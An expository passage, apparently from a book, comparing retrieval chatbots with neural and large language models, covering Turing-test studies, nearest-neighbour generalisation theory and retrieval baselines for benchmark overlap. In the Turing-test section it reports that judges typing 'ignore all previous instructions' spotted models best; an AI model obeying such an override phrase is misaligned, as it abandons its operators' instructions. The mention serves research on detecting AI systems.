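The Weibo experiment of Ji and colleagues is more informative about fit, because its labellers judged each comment against the post it was supposed to answer. The store had about 16 comments for each of its 38,016 posts. For a new post q, the system gave every candidate pair of a stored post p and its comment r the score

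score(q, (p, r)) = Σᵢ ωᵢ Φᵢ(q, (p, r))

and returned the comment with the highest total. Each Φᵢ is one measure of how well the texts match, such as the cosine between the new post and the stored post, or between the new post and the comment. Each ωᵢ is the weight of that measure. The system learned the weights from pairs of labelled comments, one suitable and one unsuitable for the same post, by adjusting them so that the suitable comment came out ahead.

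Some of the measures deal with vocabulary mismatch. One new post had a photograph of a boat at sunset near Sicily. A suitable comment from a post about a sunset in Zurich ranked 22nd because it shared no words with the new post. It rose to third after the researchers added a measure that uses learned probabilities for related words. Another measure gives more weight to words that state the topic. In one example, a user recommended one code control tool over another because it gives a team's rookie less trouble. Without the topic measure, the system's first choice was a comment by somebody who called himself a rookie. With it, the comment "A version control tool" moved from ninth to first.

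Bland all-purpose comments cannot account for much of the system's 64% success rate, because the researchers had removed very short ones such as "Wow" from the store. But that rate applies to a single reply. If each reply had an independent 64% chance of being suitable, four replies in a row would all be suitable 17% of the time, and ten in a row about 1% of the time.

The formula also helps explain the failures. It adds up evidence that two texts resemble each other, but has no term for whether the comment is true of the new post. When someone posted about an exhibition of fine china at the National Palace Museum in Taipei, the system returned a comment praising a drawing at the same museum. The match on the museum's name outweighed the one wrong word.

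### Copying against early neural networks

Between 2015 and 2021 several groups compared copied replies with replies generated by neural networks. The networks were far smaller than current language models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They still show how much fluency could raise the ratings of copied replies when the networks' replies were often ungrammatical.

*Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* tested replies to 110 Weibo posts outside the training data. Five experienced Weibo users imagined they had written each post and scored each reply 2 if it was clearly appropriate, 1 if it was general or would suit a particular situation, and 0 if it was unsuitable. The three versions of the neural model differed in how they summarised the post.

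| System | Mean score | Suitable (2) | Neutral (1) | Unsuitable (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, summary of the whole post | 0.969 | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Retrieval | 0.984 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Neural, attention to single words | 1.065 | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Neural, both combined | 1.156 | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |

Retrieval scored significantly worse than the strongest neural version and slightly better than the weakest, though that lead was not statistically significant. It had the largest share of neutral replies and the smallest share of suitable ones. A copied reply typically fit some situation, but not necessarily the user's. For example, one user wrote that in such nice weather people ought to go on an outing with some cute guys. The retrieval system answered "WenShan, let's go out to get some inspiration", which would be suitable if the user were called WenShan.

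The share of clearly suitable replies is less than half of the 64% in the earlier Weibo experiment, although the store was seven times larger. The test posts and labellers were different, but the middle category, neutral, probably explains much of the drop, because ratings like these depend a good deal on which answers the raters can choose. Suitable and neutral replies together make up 68.5%.

Customer support should suit retrieval better, since agents often work from scripts. Gangadharaiah and colleagues used 1,000 support chats about a single type of account problem. The replies their network generated averaged 4.2 words, against 11.6 for the human agents, and included "i sorry you while and you will issued". They then used the network only to turn the whole conversation so far into an embedding, found the nearest neighbour among the stored conversations, and copied what the agent had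 said at that point. This raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human agent's words, from 9.91 to 16.34. They treat BLEU as a measure of fluency, but a fluent reply with the wrong content would also score badly.

Agents sometimes had to issue a command, for instance to cancel a membership and refund the customer. The copying system often failed to do this. It issued a command on only 31% of the occasions that called for one, compared with 79% for the network. A customer could therefore receive a well-written apology without getting the refund. The best arrangement used the network to determine when to issue a command and copied a human reply the rest of the time.

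Retrieval did better in a study of film recommendation. In *Generation-based vs. Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation*, Manzoor and Jannach (2021) asked 60 people to rate how meaningful the replies of three systems were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their retrieval system averaged 3.71, and the two neural systems averaged 3.46 and 3.13. The retrieval system also edited the replies it copied. It found the five stored messages most similar to the user's last one, chose among the replies that had followed them, and replaced any film title with one that a separate component had picked for this user. It could also correct the genre or the actors. These replacements work like the labelled slot that McDermott described.

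Almost all the neural systems' replies appeared in the training data in the same or nearly the same form, so the comparison was largely between two ways of reusing old sentences. None of the three systems could answer most questions about the films themselves. When a user asked what a certain comedy was about, one system replied that it was about a group of friends "who find their lives in the world of the", leaving the sentence unfinished.

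### Language models before human judges

Current language models no longer write sentences like that, so copying has lost the advantage it had in these comparisons. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave several models the traditional Turing Test. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They took turns as judges and as the people being judged, and completed 1,023 games.

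Every language model was instructed to convince the judge that it was human, and was given recent news and details of the study. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Program | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
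| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A score of 50% means that the judges could not tell the program from a person, but inattentive judges who guessed would also produce 50%. The researchers included ELIZA to rule this out. Guessing judges would have chosen ELIZA as the human half the time, but the actual judges chose it in only 23% of games, so they could evidently recognise a weak program. GPT-4.5's 73% is well above what guessing would give. ELIZA's 23% is still surprisingly high for a program from the 1960s. Some judges who picked it said it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI.

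Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22, with the program's replies increasing from about four to about eleven. A retrieval system with 95% coverage would have an 81% chance of getting through four replies without a gap, but only a 57% chance of getting through eleven. The longer test should therefore be noticeably harder for a retrieval system, whereas Llama did equally well in both.

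*Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of those against a model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) moved the test to Finland because models had previously passed only in English, with American participants and an elaborate prompt. The researchers expected Finnish judges to do better than the American ones, but the model passed in Finnish too. There is presumably much less Finnish chat than English chat to copy from, so this result is a little harder to explain by stored replies.

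Jones and Bergen's test didn't include a retrieval system, so nobody knows how one with a large modern store would have done against the same judges. Research that compares models with real human text or behaviour doesn't settle this either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell recorded human group discussions from ones written by a model. They found this harder with Llama 3 70B than with GPT-4o, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. But the human comments were sure to fit because they appeared in the discussions people had written them for, whereas a retrieval system has to move comments into a new discussion.

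*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users, played by 31 language models, with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they lacked realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. Messages copied from the logs of many different customers would at least preserve the customers' variety and frustration, though these might not appear at the right moments.

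### What a rating can show about generalisation

Generalisation means answering correctly when no stored or training example supplies the answer. A good rating from human judges is some evidence of it if the conversation is long enough. Suppose the judge always detects the program when its store lacks a suitable reply, and otherwise guesses. A retrieval system with suitable replies to 95% of messages would then win about 41% of games with four replies and 28% of games with eleven. Llama won 56% of the longer games, twice that rate. The assumption is too strict, since judges forgive some odd replies, but a program that does this well must be producing acceptable replies nearly all the time. A program that copies whole replies from a store with noticeable gaps is unlikely to do that.

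It is unclear whether any of those replies required generalisation, because the judges mostly kept to familiar topics. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen point out that training data contain a lot of writing about experiences such as being in love, so these may be easy for a model to imitate. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as typos, and a copied reply keeps its author's typos and slang.

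The judges who did best had typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. These messages may have worked because they are less likely to have a suitable stored reply. But few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Testing the explanation would require checking each message for close matches in the training data and comparing the ratings for messages with and without them, much as an overlap split does with test questions.

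Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to generalisation. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model's parameters. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A low rating is therefore no better as evidence of generalisation than a high one. GPT-4o without a persona scored slightly below ELIZA, but a program with a few hundred hand-written patterns clearly doesn't cope better with new questions.

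## What it means to generalise, and how far a nearest neighbour does

Whether a retrieval system generalises depends on what the word means. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) define it roughly as a model's ability to transfer what it has learned from past experience to new experiences. They reviewed 449 papers on language processing and found no real agreement about which kind of generalisation matters. Some researchers tested whether a model could combine familiar parts in new ways, while others tested whether it could cope with a new subject, task or language. A program can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it helps to consider each ability separately.

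### Five steps, from recall to rules

Suppose a hotel's retrieval system stores pairs of messages and replies, including "What time is breakfast?" with "From seven to ten"; "I'm Tom, can I check in?" with "Of course, Tom"; "Do you take dogs?" with "Small ones, yes"; and "How much are two nights?" with "£170". New guests then write in.

| Step | New message | What a good reply takes |
|---|---|---|
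| Exact recall | What time is breakfast? | Returning "From seven to ten" |
| Recognising a paraphrase | When can I eat in the morning? | Returning the same reply, though the two questions share no words |
| Adapting a stored reply | I'm Priya, can I check in? | Changing "Tom" to "Priya" |
| Recombining parts | What time is breakfast, and do you take dogs? | Joining two stored replies |
| Applying a rule | How much are seven nights? | Working out £595 from the price of two nights |

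A system that returns whole replies can achieve exact recall, because an identical message gets the highest possible similarity score. It can also recognise a paraphrase if its similarity function places the two questions close together. Word counts would give the breakfast questions a score of 0, but good embeddings should match them. The remaining steps require building a reply, which a system that only copies whole replies cannot do. The film recommender could adapt its copied sentences by replacing the titles, but only because its designers had added a component to edit them.

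The program can still produce the right words by luck. If another Priya checked in last year, "Of course, Priya" is already in the store, and the program can produce it by recall alone. So a correct reply doesn't show which step produced it. A program also doesn't have to master the steps in order. A pocket calculator, for example, applies rules to new cases but cannot recognise a paraphrase.

### The argument that copying cannot generalise

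The usual case against retrieval systems is short:

1. The output of a retrieval system is always one of its stored replies.
2. For some messages, no stored reply is acceptable.
3. So the system fails on those messages.

The conclusion follows, and the claim about output is true of any system that copies whole replies. The claim about missing replies is false of Block's complete table but true of any store that people could actually build. How often it matters depends on the conversation. Gandhe and Traum (2010), in *I've said it before, and I'll say it again*, divided nine collections of dialogue into a store and a test set. They then counted how many test utterances already appeared in the store, either word for word or in a close match. A close match scored at least 0.8 on a measure that takes account of word stems and synonyms. Five of the collections show the range:

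| Dialogue | Utterances in store | Exact match | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors questioning a virtual soldier | 17,755 | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Practice calls for artillery fire | 995 | 53.6% | 83.2% |
| Telephone conversations | 19,741 | 35.8% | 44.2% |
| Planning for emergency services | 5,765 | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Soldiers practising questioning on a virtual character | 1,455 | 18.7% | 30.8% |

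Calls for artillery fire vary so little that fewer than a thousand stored utterances cover most of them. The store of telephone utterances is about twenty times larger but has an exact match for only about a third of what people said. Both shares are minimum figures for how often an acceptable utterance was available, because a stored utterance might have been acceptable without matching exactly.

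Gandhe and Traum separate the question of whether the store holds a good enough utterance from the question of whether the program can find it. The argument concerns only replies missing from the store. But in many of the standard examples of failure, the store may well hold a good enough reply that the program fails to find.

A guest might give a name that appears in no stored reply, such as "Priya", and later ask "What's my name?" No stored reply can then answer directly. But "You told me a minute ago!" would suit any guest, and a lenient judge might accept it. Whether an acceptable reply exists therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is.

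The program can get a sum wrong even when the right answer is in its store. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, so a store is unlikely to contain "347 + 702". But the answers run only from 200 to 1,998, so any store with a lot of arithmetic in it probably has "1,049" somewhere, perhaps as the reply to "346 + 703". By shared words, "347 + 701" is a closer match, so the program answers 1,048. With ten-digit numbers there are about 18 billion possible answers, so the right one is probably missing from the store.

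With negation, too, the difficulty is mostly in finding the right reply, since a hotel's store could easily hold different answers for guests and non-guests. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) used a test in which each item has two documents that differ only by a negation, such as a box being locked or unlocked, and two queries, each of which fits one of the documents. A search program scores a point only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing scores 25%. A program that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and scores nothing, which explains why many earlier systems did worse than chance. Language models that read the query together with the candidate documents and ranked them did best. They still did worse than people, though the test included no models later than early 2025.

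Questions that depend on earlier turns are hard for the plain procedure because it looks only at the latest message. "And on Sundays?" could be about the pool or about breakfast. *Sequential Matching Network* (2016) describes a partial remedy. The program takes the five keywords with the highest TF-IDF scores from the earlier turns, adds them to the new message and searches with the longer text. It then ranks the replies it finds against the whole conversation. The search would probably include "pool" if the guest had asked about the pool, but also if the guest had said "not the pool, the gym".

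The argument is sound, but it proves less than people sometimes think. Humans also meet questions they cannot answer, and nobody concludes that they cannot generalise. A retrieval system's specific weakness is that it cannot work out an answer when no stored pair already provides one.

### Copying smaller pieces

The claim about output weakens when a program copies something smaller than a whole reply. Suppose the hotel's store contains "The pool opens at nine" and "Breakfast starts at seven". A program that copies phrases could produce "The pool opens at seven", which nobody wrote. If a thousand replies each split into three interchangeable phrases, the program can combine them in a billion ways. If it copies single words, the claim is only that every word in its output occurs in the store. That is also true of nearly everything people say, so it doesn't imply that the program will fail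 on anything.

Some systems fall between these extremes. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) mention earlier programs that edit or refine stored sentences, while their own nearest-neighbour language model looks up one token at a time. Millière and Buckner write that many empiricist philosophers have thought that copying abstract patterns from experience, if flexible enough, could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity.

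But "The pool opens at seven" is false. A whole reply is at least fluent, and somebody once meant it as an answer to something. Many of a billion combinations of phrases are untrue or ungrammatical, and nothing in the store shows which one suits the new message. With smaller units the program can form a new and correct sentence, but it needs some further ability to pick that sentence out. So the objection that a program "only reuses words it has seen" has little force until somebody shows how the program chooses them.

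### A sense in which nearest neighbours do generalise

In statistics, to generalise often means only to predict well on new cases from the same source as the stored ones. A nearest-neighbour program can do this, and in 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved how well it does with unlimited data.

Their result is simplest with two classes. Suppose the hotel wants to sort messages into complaints and everything else. The program finds the nearest stored message and copies its label. Let R be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve. R is usually above zero because the same words, such as "The room is warm", are sometimes a complaint and sometimes not. As the store grows without limit, the program's error rate approaches a value no higher than

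2R(1 − R)

If R is 0.10, this bound is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.18. The error rate from copying one neighbour's label is therefore at most 8 percentage points higher than that of the best possible method.

Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a set of lecture notes, explains where the 2 comes from. With enough data, the nearest stored message is so close to the new one that both have practically the same probability p of being a complaint. The program makes an error when one is a complaint and the other isn't, which has probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). The best method always picks the likelier label, so its probability of error, q, is the smaller of p and 1 − p. In terms of q, the nearest neighbour's probability of error is 2q(1 − q). R is the average of q over all messages, and because the curve q(1 − q) bends downwards, the program's average error is at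 most 2R(1 − R).

The program often does better than this limit. In *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh worked through an example with two overlapping bell curves. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour's error was 0.225, below the formula's limit of 0.267 but above the best possible error of 0.159.

Contrary to a common assumption, the theorem also shows that a program can store every example exactly and still generalise in this sense. Every stored message is its own nearest neighbour, so the program reproduces all its stored labels, but it also predicts new cases, as *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024) points out. The guarantee is more useful when R is small. If the best method errs 0.001% of the time, the nearest neighbour will err at most about 0.002% of the time. If the best method errs 25% of the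 time, the limit is 37.5%, not far from the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the stored and new messages are independent draws from the same source. Cover and Hart also assumed that the probability of each label changes smoothly almost everywhere from one message to another. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the limit holds without this second assumption. Smoothness still matters in practice because without it the error can approach its limit arbitrarily slowly.

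For decades, researchers in language processing tested models on a random part of their data that they had set aside, much as the theorem assumes. Hupkes and colleagues cite many models that did very well on such tests but failed when the topic, style or sentence structure changed.

### How quickly neighbours get closer

No store is unlimited, so it matters how fast the nearest neighbour approaches as the store grows. Suppose each message is a point in a space with d dimensions. The probability that a random stored message lies within a small distance r of the new one is roughly proportional to rᵈ, just as the area of a circle grows with r² and the volume of a ball with r³. With n stored messages, the expected number within that distance is proportional to n × rᵈ. The nearest neighbour typically lies where this number is about 1, so its distance shrinks roughly as

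n^(−1/d)

Halving the distance therefore requires a store 2ᵈ times as large. Snapp and colleagues showed that, for smooth problems, the gap between the program's error and its limit shrinks as n^(−2/d), so halving that gap requires a store only 2^(d/2) times as large.

| Dimensions | Growth of the store that halves the distance | Growth that halves the gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
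| 10 | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,024 times |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion times | 65,536 times |

Nearest neighbours may still work on embeddings, though many have 768 numbers or more, because texts don't fill the whole space. They may vary in far fewer directions than their vectors have numbers, just as a curved sheet of paper has only two dimensions although it sits in a three-dimensional room. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that when predictions are averaged over several neighbours, the rate at which error falls as examples are added depends on the number of directions in which the data vary near the new point.

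Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used 10,000 Wikipedia texts to estimate the intrinsic dimension of embeddings from five models. The estimates ranged from 11 to 81, and from 32 to 81 when the models were set up to embed search queries. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports lower figures, between 4 and 32, for machine-written variations on a single text. Twenty dimensions is a realistic example and perhaps a generous one. In 20 dimensions, making the store a thousand times larger brings the nearest neighbour only 29% closer.

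Very common messages, such as greetings and stock questions, avoid this problem because the store holds exact copies of them. Devroye also analysed inputs that recur exactly, and found that if the program takes the most frequent label among the identical stored cases, its error on those inputs approaches the lowest possible error instead of up to twice as much. Vastly more data is needed only for the rarer messages, where a retrieval system is already weakest.

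### Why conversation fits the theorem badly

Each complaint has one right label, but "How was your weekend?" has thousands of acceptable replies. If the label is the exact reply somebody gave, even the best possible program will nearly always fail to predict it, so R is close to 1 and a limit of about twice R excludes nothing. A copied reply may also be perfectly good even if it differs completely from the original. It still counts as an error under the theorem, which can make a retrieval system look much worse than it is.

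The theorem's assumptions also fail in conversation. The turns are not independent draws, because people respond to what the program has just said. The right reply can also change abruptly between messages that are close together, as the questions about when the bank opens and closes showed. The theorem is a better guide to narrow decisions within a conversation, such as whether a customer wants a refund, than to the choice of a whole reply.

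### The similarity function does the generalising

Everything so far depends on which messages count as near each other. Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019) show how much this matters in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*. They gave each program a message and 100 possible replies, including the original, and the program picked the reply most similar to the message. Plain retrieval compares the message with stored messages instead, but this test isolates the similarity function because every program chose from the same kind of list.

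| Similarity function | Reddit | Film and TV subtitles | Amazon product questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 26.7% | 10.9% | 51.8% |
| BERT-large, a general language network, used as it came | 14.8% | 12.2% | 25.9% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, large version | 41.4% | 14.9% | 51.3% |
| Network trained on the same kind of dialogue | 61.3% | 30.6% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 1%. On Reddit, matching with a network trained on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, instead of by shared words, more than doubled the score, although the available replies were no better. BERT did worse than shared words on two of the three collections, so learned embeddings don't always help. Every function probably chose acceptable replies more often than its score indicates, since some of the other 99 replies may also have been suitable. The way similarity is measured also mattered in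 the nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal and colleagues, which improved predictions far more than a substitute that matched only short word sequences.

In an extreme case, a retrieval system could answer any addition question from a store with one example per answer. Its similarity function would have to give the same vector to all sums with equal answers, such as "347 + 702" and "1,000 + 49". The replies would still be copies, but the similarity function would be doing the arithmetic, because it would have to add the numbers to assign the right vector.

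Real embeddings do this to a smaller degree. A system that matches "When can I eat in the morning?" with a question about breakfast depends on a network that has learned how people use those words. Sometimes that network is itself an adapted language model. E5-mistral, one of the embedding models that Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested, is a further-trained version of the language model Mistral-7B. A retrieval system that uses such embeddings gets some of its ability from the kind of model that researchers may want to compare it with.

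A nearest-neighbour system also inherits the weaknesses of its embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that embeddings have the same trouble with negation, as in "I go to school" and "I don't go to school", as with opposites. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail even a simple example of this kind.

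### An exact meaning for "without generalising"

A program answers a question correctly without generalising if both of these are true:

1. Its store or training data already pair the same question, in the same or different words, with that whole answer.
2. The program produces the answer by copying it from there.

The definition refers to the whole answer because a program can assemble any answer from stored words. It allows for different wording because a paraphrase already gives the program what it needs to return. Recognising the paraphrase may still require generalisation, but that generalisation comes from the similarity function and its training. Anyone who uses a retrieval system to measure copying should therefore name its similarity function.

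Researchers with access to the data can search it for a matching pair. A retrieval system copies by design, but a language model might have worked out an answer even if it had seen it before, so finding the pair does not prove that the model copied. A correct answer without a matching pair does not prove that a program generalised, either. A retrieval system that happens to match "347 + 702" with "346 + 703" will correctly answer 1,049, and researchers would have to test it on more sums to find out that it was lucky.

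## How a retrieval baseline tests a model

Researchers usually cannot see whether a language model copied an answer or worked it out, but they can use a retrieval baseline to estimate what copying alone would score on a particular test. If the baseline scores as well as the model, the score gives no reason to think that the model did more than copy. The earlier chatbot comparisons treated retrieval systems as rivals and measured which replies people preferred. Here the retrieval system doesn't have to perform well, because researchers use it only as a reference point for the model's score.

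### The procedure

A full test has six steps:

1. Choose the store. Researchers usually take the questions and answers that the developers trained the model on, since the model could have copied those.
2. Choose the similarity function that will find the nearest stored question.
3. Choose a scoring rule and apply it to both programs. For short factual answers the usual rule is exact match. An answer counts only if it is identical to an accepted one, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.
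4. Run the model and the baseline on the same questions.
5. Make an overlap split, which divides the questions by whether they or their answers also occur in the training data, and score each part separately.
6. Compare the two programs question by question.

Scoring by exact match slightly favours a program that copies, because the stored answers have the same style as the accepted ones. A model that gives the right date in a different format may get no credit.

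The last step matters because two totals can hide a lot. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which the model gets 300 right and the baseline 280. Let b be the number of questions that only the model gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The lead is b − c, and as a rule of thumb it is too large to put down to luck if

b − c > 2√(b + c)

If b is 25 and c is 5, the threshold is about 11, so a lead of 20 is convincing. If b is 170 and c is 150, the lead is still 20 but the threshold is about 36, and a different set of questions might well have put the baseline ahead. In the second case the programs also succeed on largely different questions, which the totals don't show.

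The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline matches or beats the model | Copying from this store is enough to earn the model's score | Whether the model copied |
| The model leads only on questions that repeat training questions | The model recognises repeated questions better than the similarity function does | Whether it can answer new ones |
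| The model leads on questions with no overlap | The model gives answers that this store could not supply | Whether it took them from other text |
| The totals are close, but the programs get different questions right | The programs reach their answers in different ways | How the model reaches its answers |

### Three tests full of repeated questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, carried out most of this procedure on three popular sets of factual questions, which researchers were using to test how much knowledge language models could store and recall. The models are now old, but the study is still a clear example of the method.

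| Test | Source of the questions | Training questions | Test questions | Test answers also in training | Test questions repeated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 79,168 | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | 78,785 | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | A search engine | 3,778 | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

Each test came from a single collection of questions split at random into a training set and a test set. No question appeared word for word in both sets, so a search for exact duplicates would have found nothing wrong.

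A computer could count the repeated answers, but people had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Lewis and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from each test. For each question, a program listed up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer, and three expert annotators looked for a paraphrase with the same answer. If the program found no training question with a similar answer, it marked the test question as not repeated. Two people checked a sample of 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound because the annotators might have missed some repeats but were unlikely to invent any.

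Most repeats were easy to recognise. In a sample of 100, 81 differed by only a word or two. Two questions, for example, asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but one named the band and the other called the work a movie. Another 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases. The remaining five were harder. In one of these, the test question asked which North Sea island Saint Aidan and Saint Cuthbert had both lived on, while its match in the training data mentioned only Aidan and added that the island shared its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

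The researchers then distinguished three behaviours that a test might measure:

- *Question memorisation* is recalling the answer to a question from the training data, perhaps in other words.
- *Answer classification* is answering a new question whose answer also occurs in the training data. A program could do this by choosing from a long list of answers it has already met.
- *QA generalisation* is answering a new question with an answer that never occurs in the training data.

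### What the baseline scored

The study compared five models with two retrieval baselines. T5-11B and BART were closed-book models, meaning that they had to answer from their parameters alone. BART was much the smaller of the two. The open-book models, called FID, RAG and DPR, first searched Wikipedia and then used what they found. Both baselines returned the answer to the most similar training question. One measured similarity by TF-IDF and the other by embeddings, which it took from the part of DPR that encodes questions. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in per cent:

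| System | Whole test | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (open-book) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
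| Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART correctly answered 26.5% of a set of questions people had asked Google, about the same as a program that could only copy answers from the training data. On questions that didn't overlap with the training data, BART got fewer than one in a hundred right, so its overall score overstates how well it could answer new questions.

The baselines could only copy training answers, so they were bound to score 0 in the last column. Their scores in the column before it come from lucky matches. For example, if the nearest training question is who sang a song and the test question is who wrote it, the same name may answer both.

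T5-11B answered 9.4% of these questions, and 22.0% of such questions in WebQuestions, without being able to copy the answer from any training question. It may still have recalled the answers from the large amount of text it was trained on before it was trained on questions. Its developers also trained it on the questions that the other models' developers kept aside for tuning. The overlap check did not cover those, so a few repeats may have gone unnoticed.

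BART's totals on all three tests were close to those of the stronger baseline:

| Test | BART | Nearest neighbour, embeddings | Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.5 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| TriviaQA | 26.7 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| WebQuestions | 27.4 | 26.4 | 19.4 |

The baseline with embeddings beat BART on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and lost on WebQuestions, but only the TriviaQA difference is too large to put down to chance. The baseline's lead on Natural Questions is about seven questions out of 3,610. By the rule of thumb above, that would be convincing only if there were a dozen or fewer questions that one program got right and the other got wrong, which is hardly possible when each answered more than 900 correctly. BART's lead on WebQuestions is about 20 questions and is probably luck too. On TriviaQA the baseline's lead is about 249 questions, which passes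 the threshold however the right answers were distributed. Overall, BART did not clearly beat copying on any of the three tests.

### Rebuilding the totals

The overlap split also shows where each model's total came from. On Natural Questions, 32.5% of the questions were repeats. Another 31.1% shared only their answer with the training data (63.6% minus 32.5%), and the remaining 36.4% had no overlap. Multiplying each share by the score on that part gives its contribution to the total. For BART the sum is

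0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 25.4

The first term is 22.0, so about 86% of BART's score came from repeated questions. Doing the same for other systems gives:

| System | Repeated questions | Repeated answers only | No overlap | Rebuilt total | Reported total | Share from repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 23.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 46% |
| T5-11B | 25.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 71% |
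| BART | 22.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 86% |
| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | 22.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 91% |

The rebuilt totals differ slightly from the reported ones because they cover only the 1,000 questions the annotators checked, not all 3,610. A random sample of that size typically gives a score a little over a point off the true one. All four rebuilt totals are too low, probably because the sample happened to be slightly harder than the rest of the test. Every system was scored on the same sample, so this would have lowered all their scores.

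BART may not have copied all of that 86% of its right answers, since it might have answered some of the questions correctly anyway. Repeated questions are also likely to be easier, because a question that several people ask is often about something famous. FID searched Wikipedia for every question, yet its score also fell by half between the repeated questions and those with no overlap. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are rarer among the questions with no overlap. The drop between the columns therefore reflects both the lost chance to copy and the harder questions, and the split cannot separate the two.

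### BART's wrong answers

If BART was choosing from remembered answers, its mistakes should also come from the training data. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, checked this on WebQuestions. Of BART's 609 correct answers, 604 were among the training answers, and the other five combined words from training answers with words from the question. Of all BART's answers, right or wrong, 88.5% were training answers, but a training answer was correct for only 59.3% of the questions, so BART often gave training answers to questions that needed something else.

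The researchers also tried BART on SQuAD, a dataset in which only about 1% of test questions repeat a training question and 24% share an answer with one. BART's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 30.0% on their version of WebQuestions. Low overlap may not explain the whole drop, since each SQuAD question normally comes with a passage containing the answer, and some are probably hard to understand without it.

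Training BART on the passages first raised its accuracy only to 1.8%. To see why, the researchers blanked out the answers in passages BART had trained on and asked it to restore them. After training on 20 passages, it restored 87% of the blanks, but after training on about 6,000, it restored only 4%. BART may have relied so heavily on training answers because it remembered little else. But BART is only one small model, and T5-11B's results suggest that this doesn't hold for larger ones.

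### Choosing a fair similarity function

A critic can object that a crude similarity function makes the baseline too easy to beat. If the researchers had run only the TF-IDF baseline, for example, BART would have won on all three tests by three to eight points, and they might have concluded that it did more than copy. The stronger baseline removed that advantage using the same stored answers, because it found the right training question more often.

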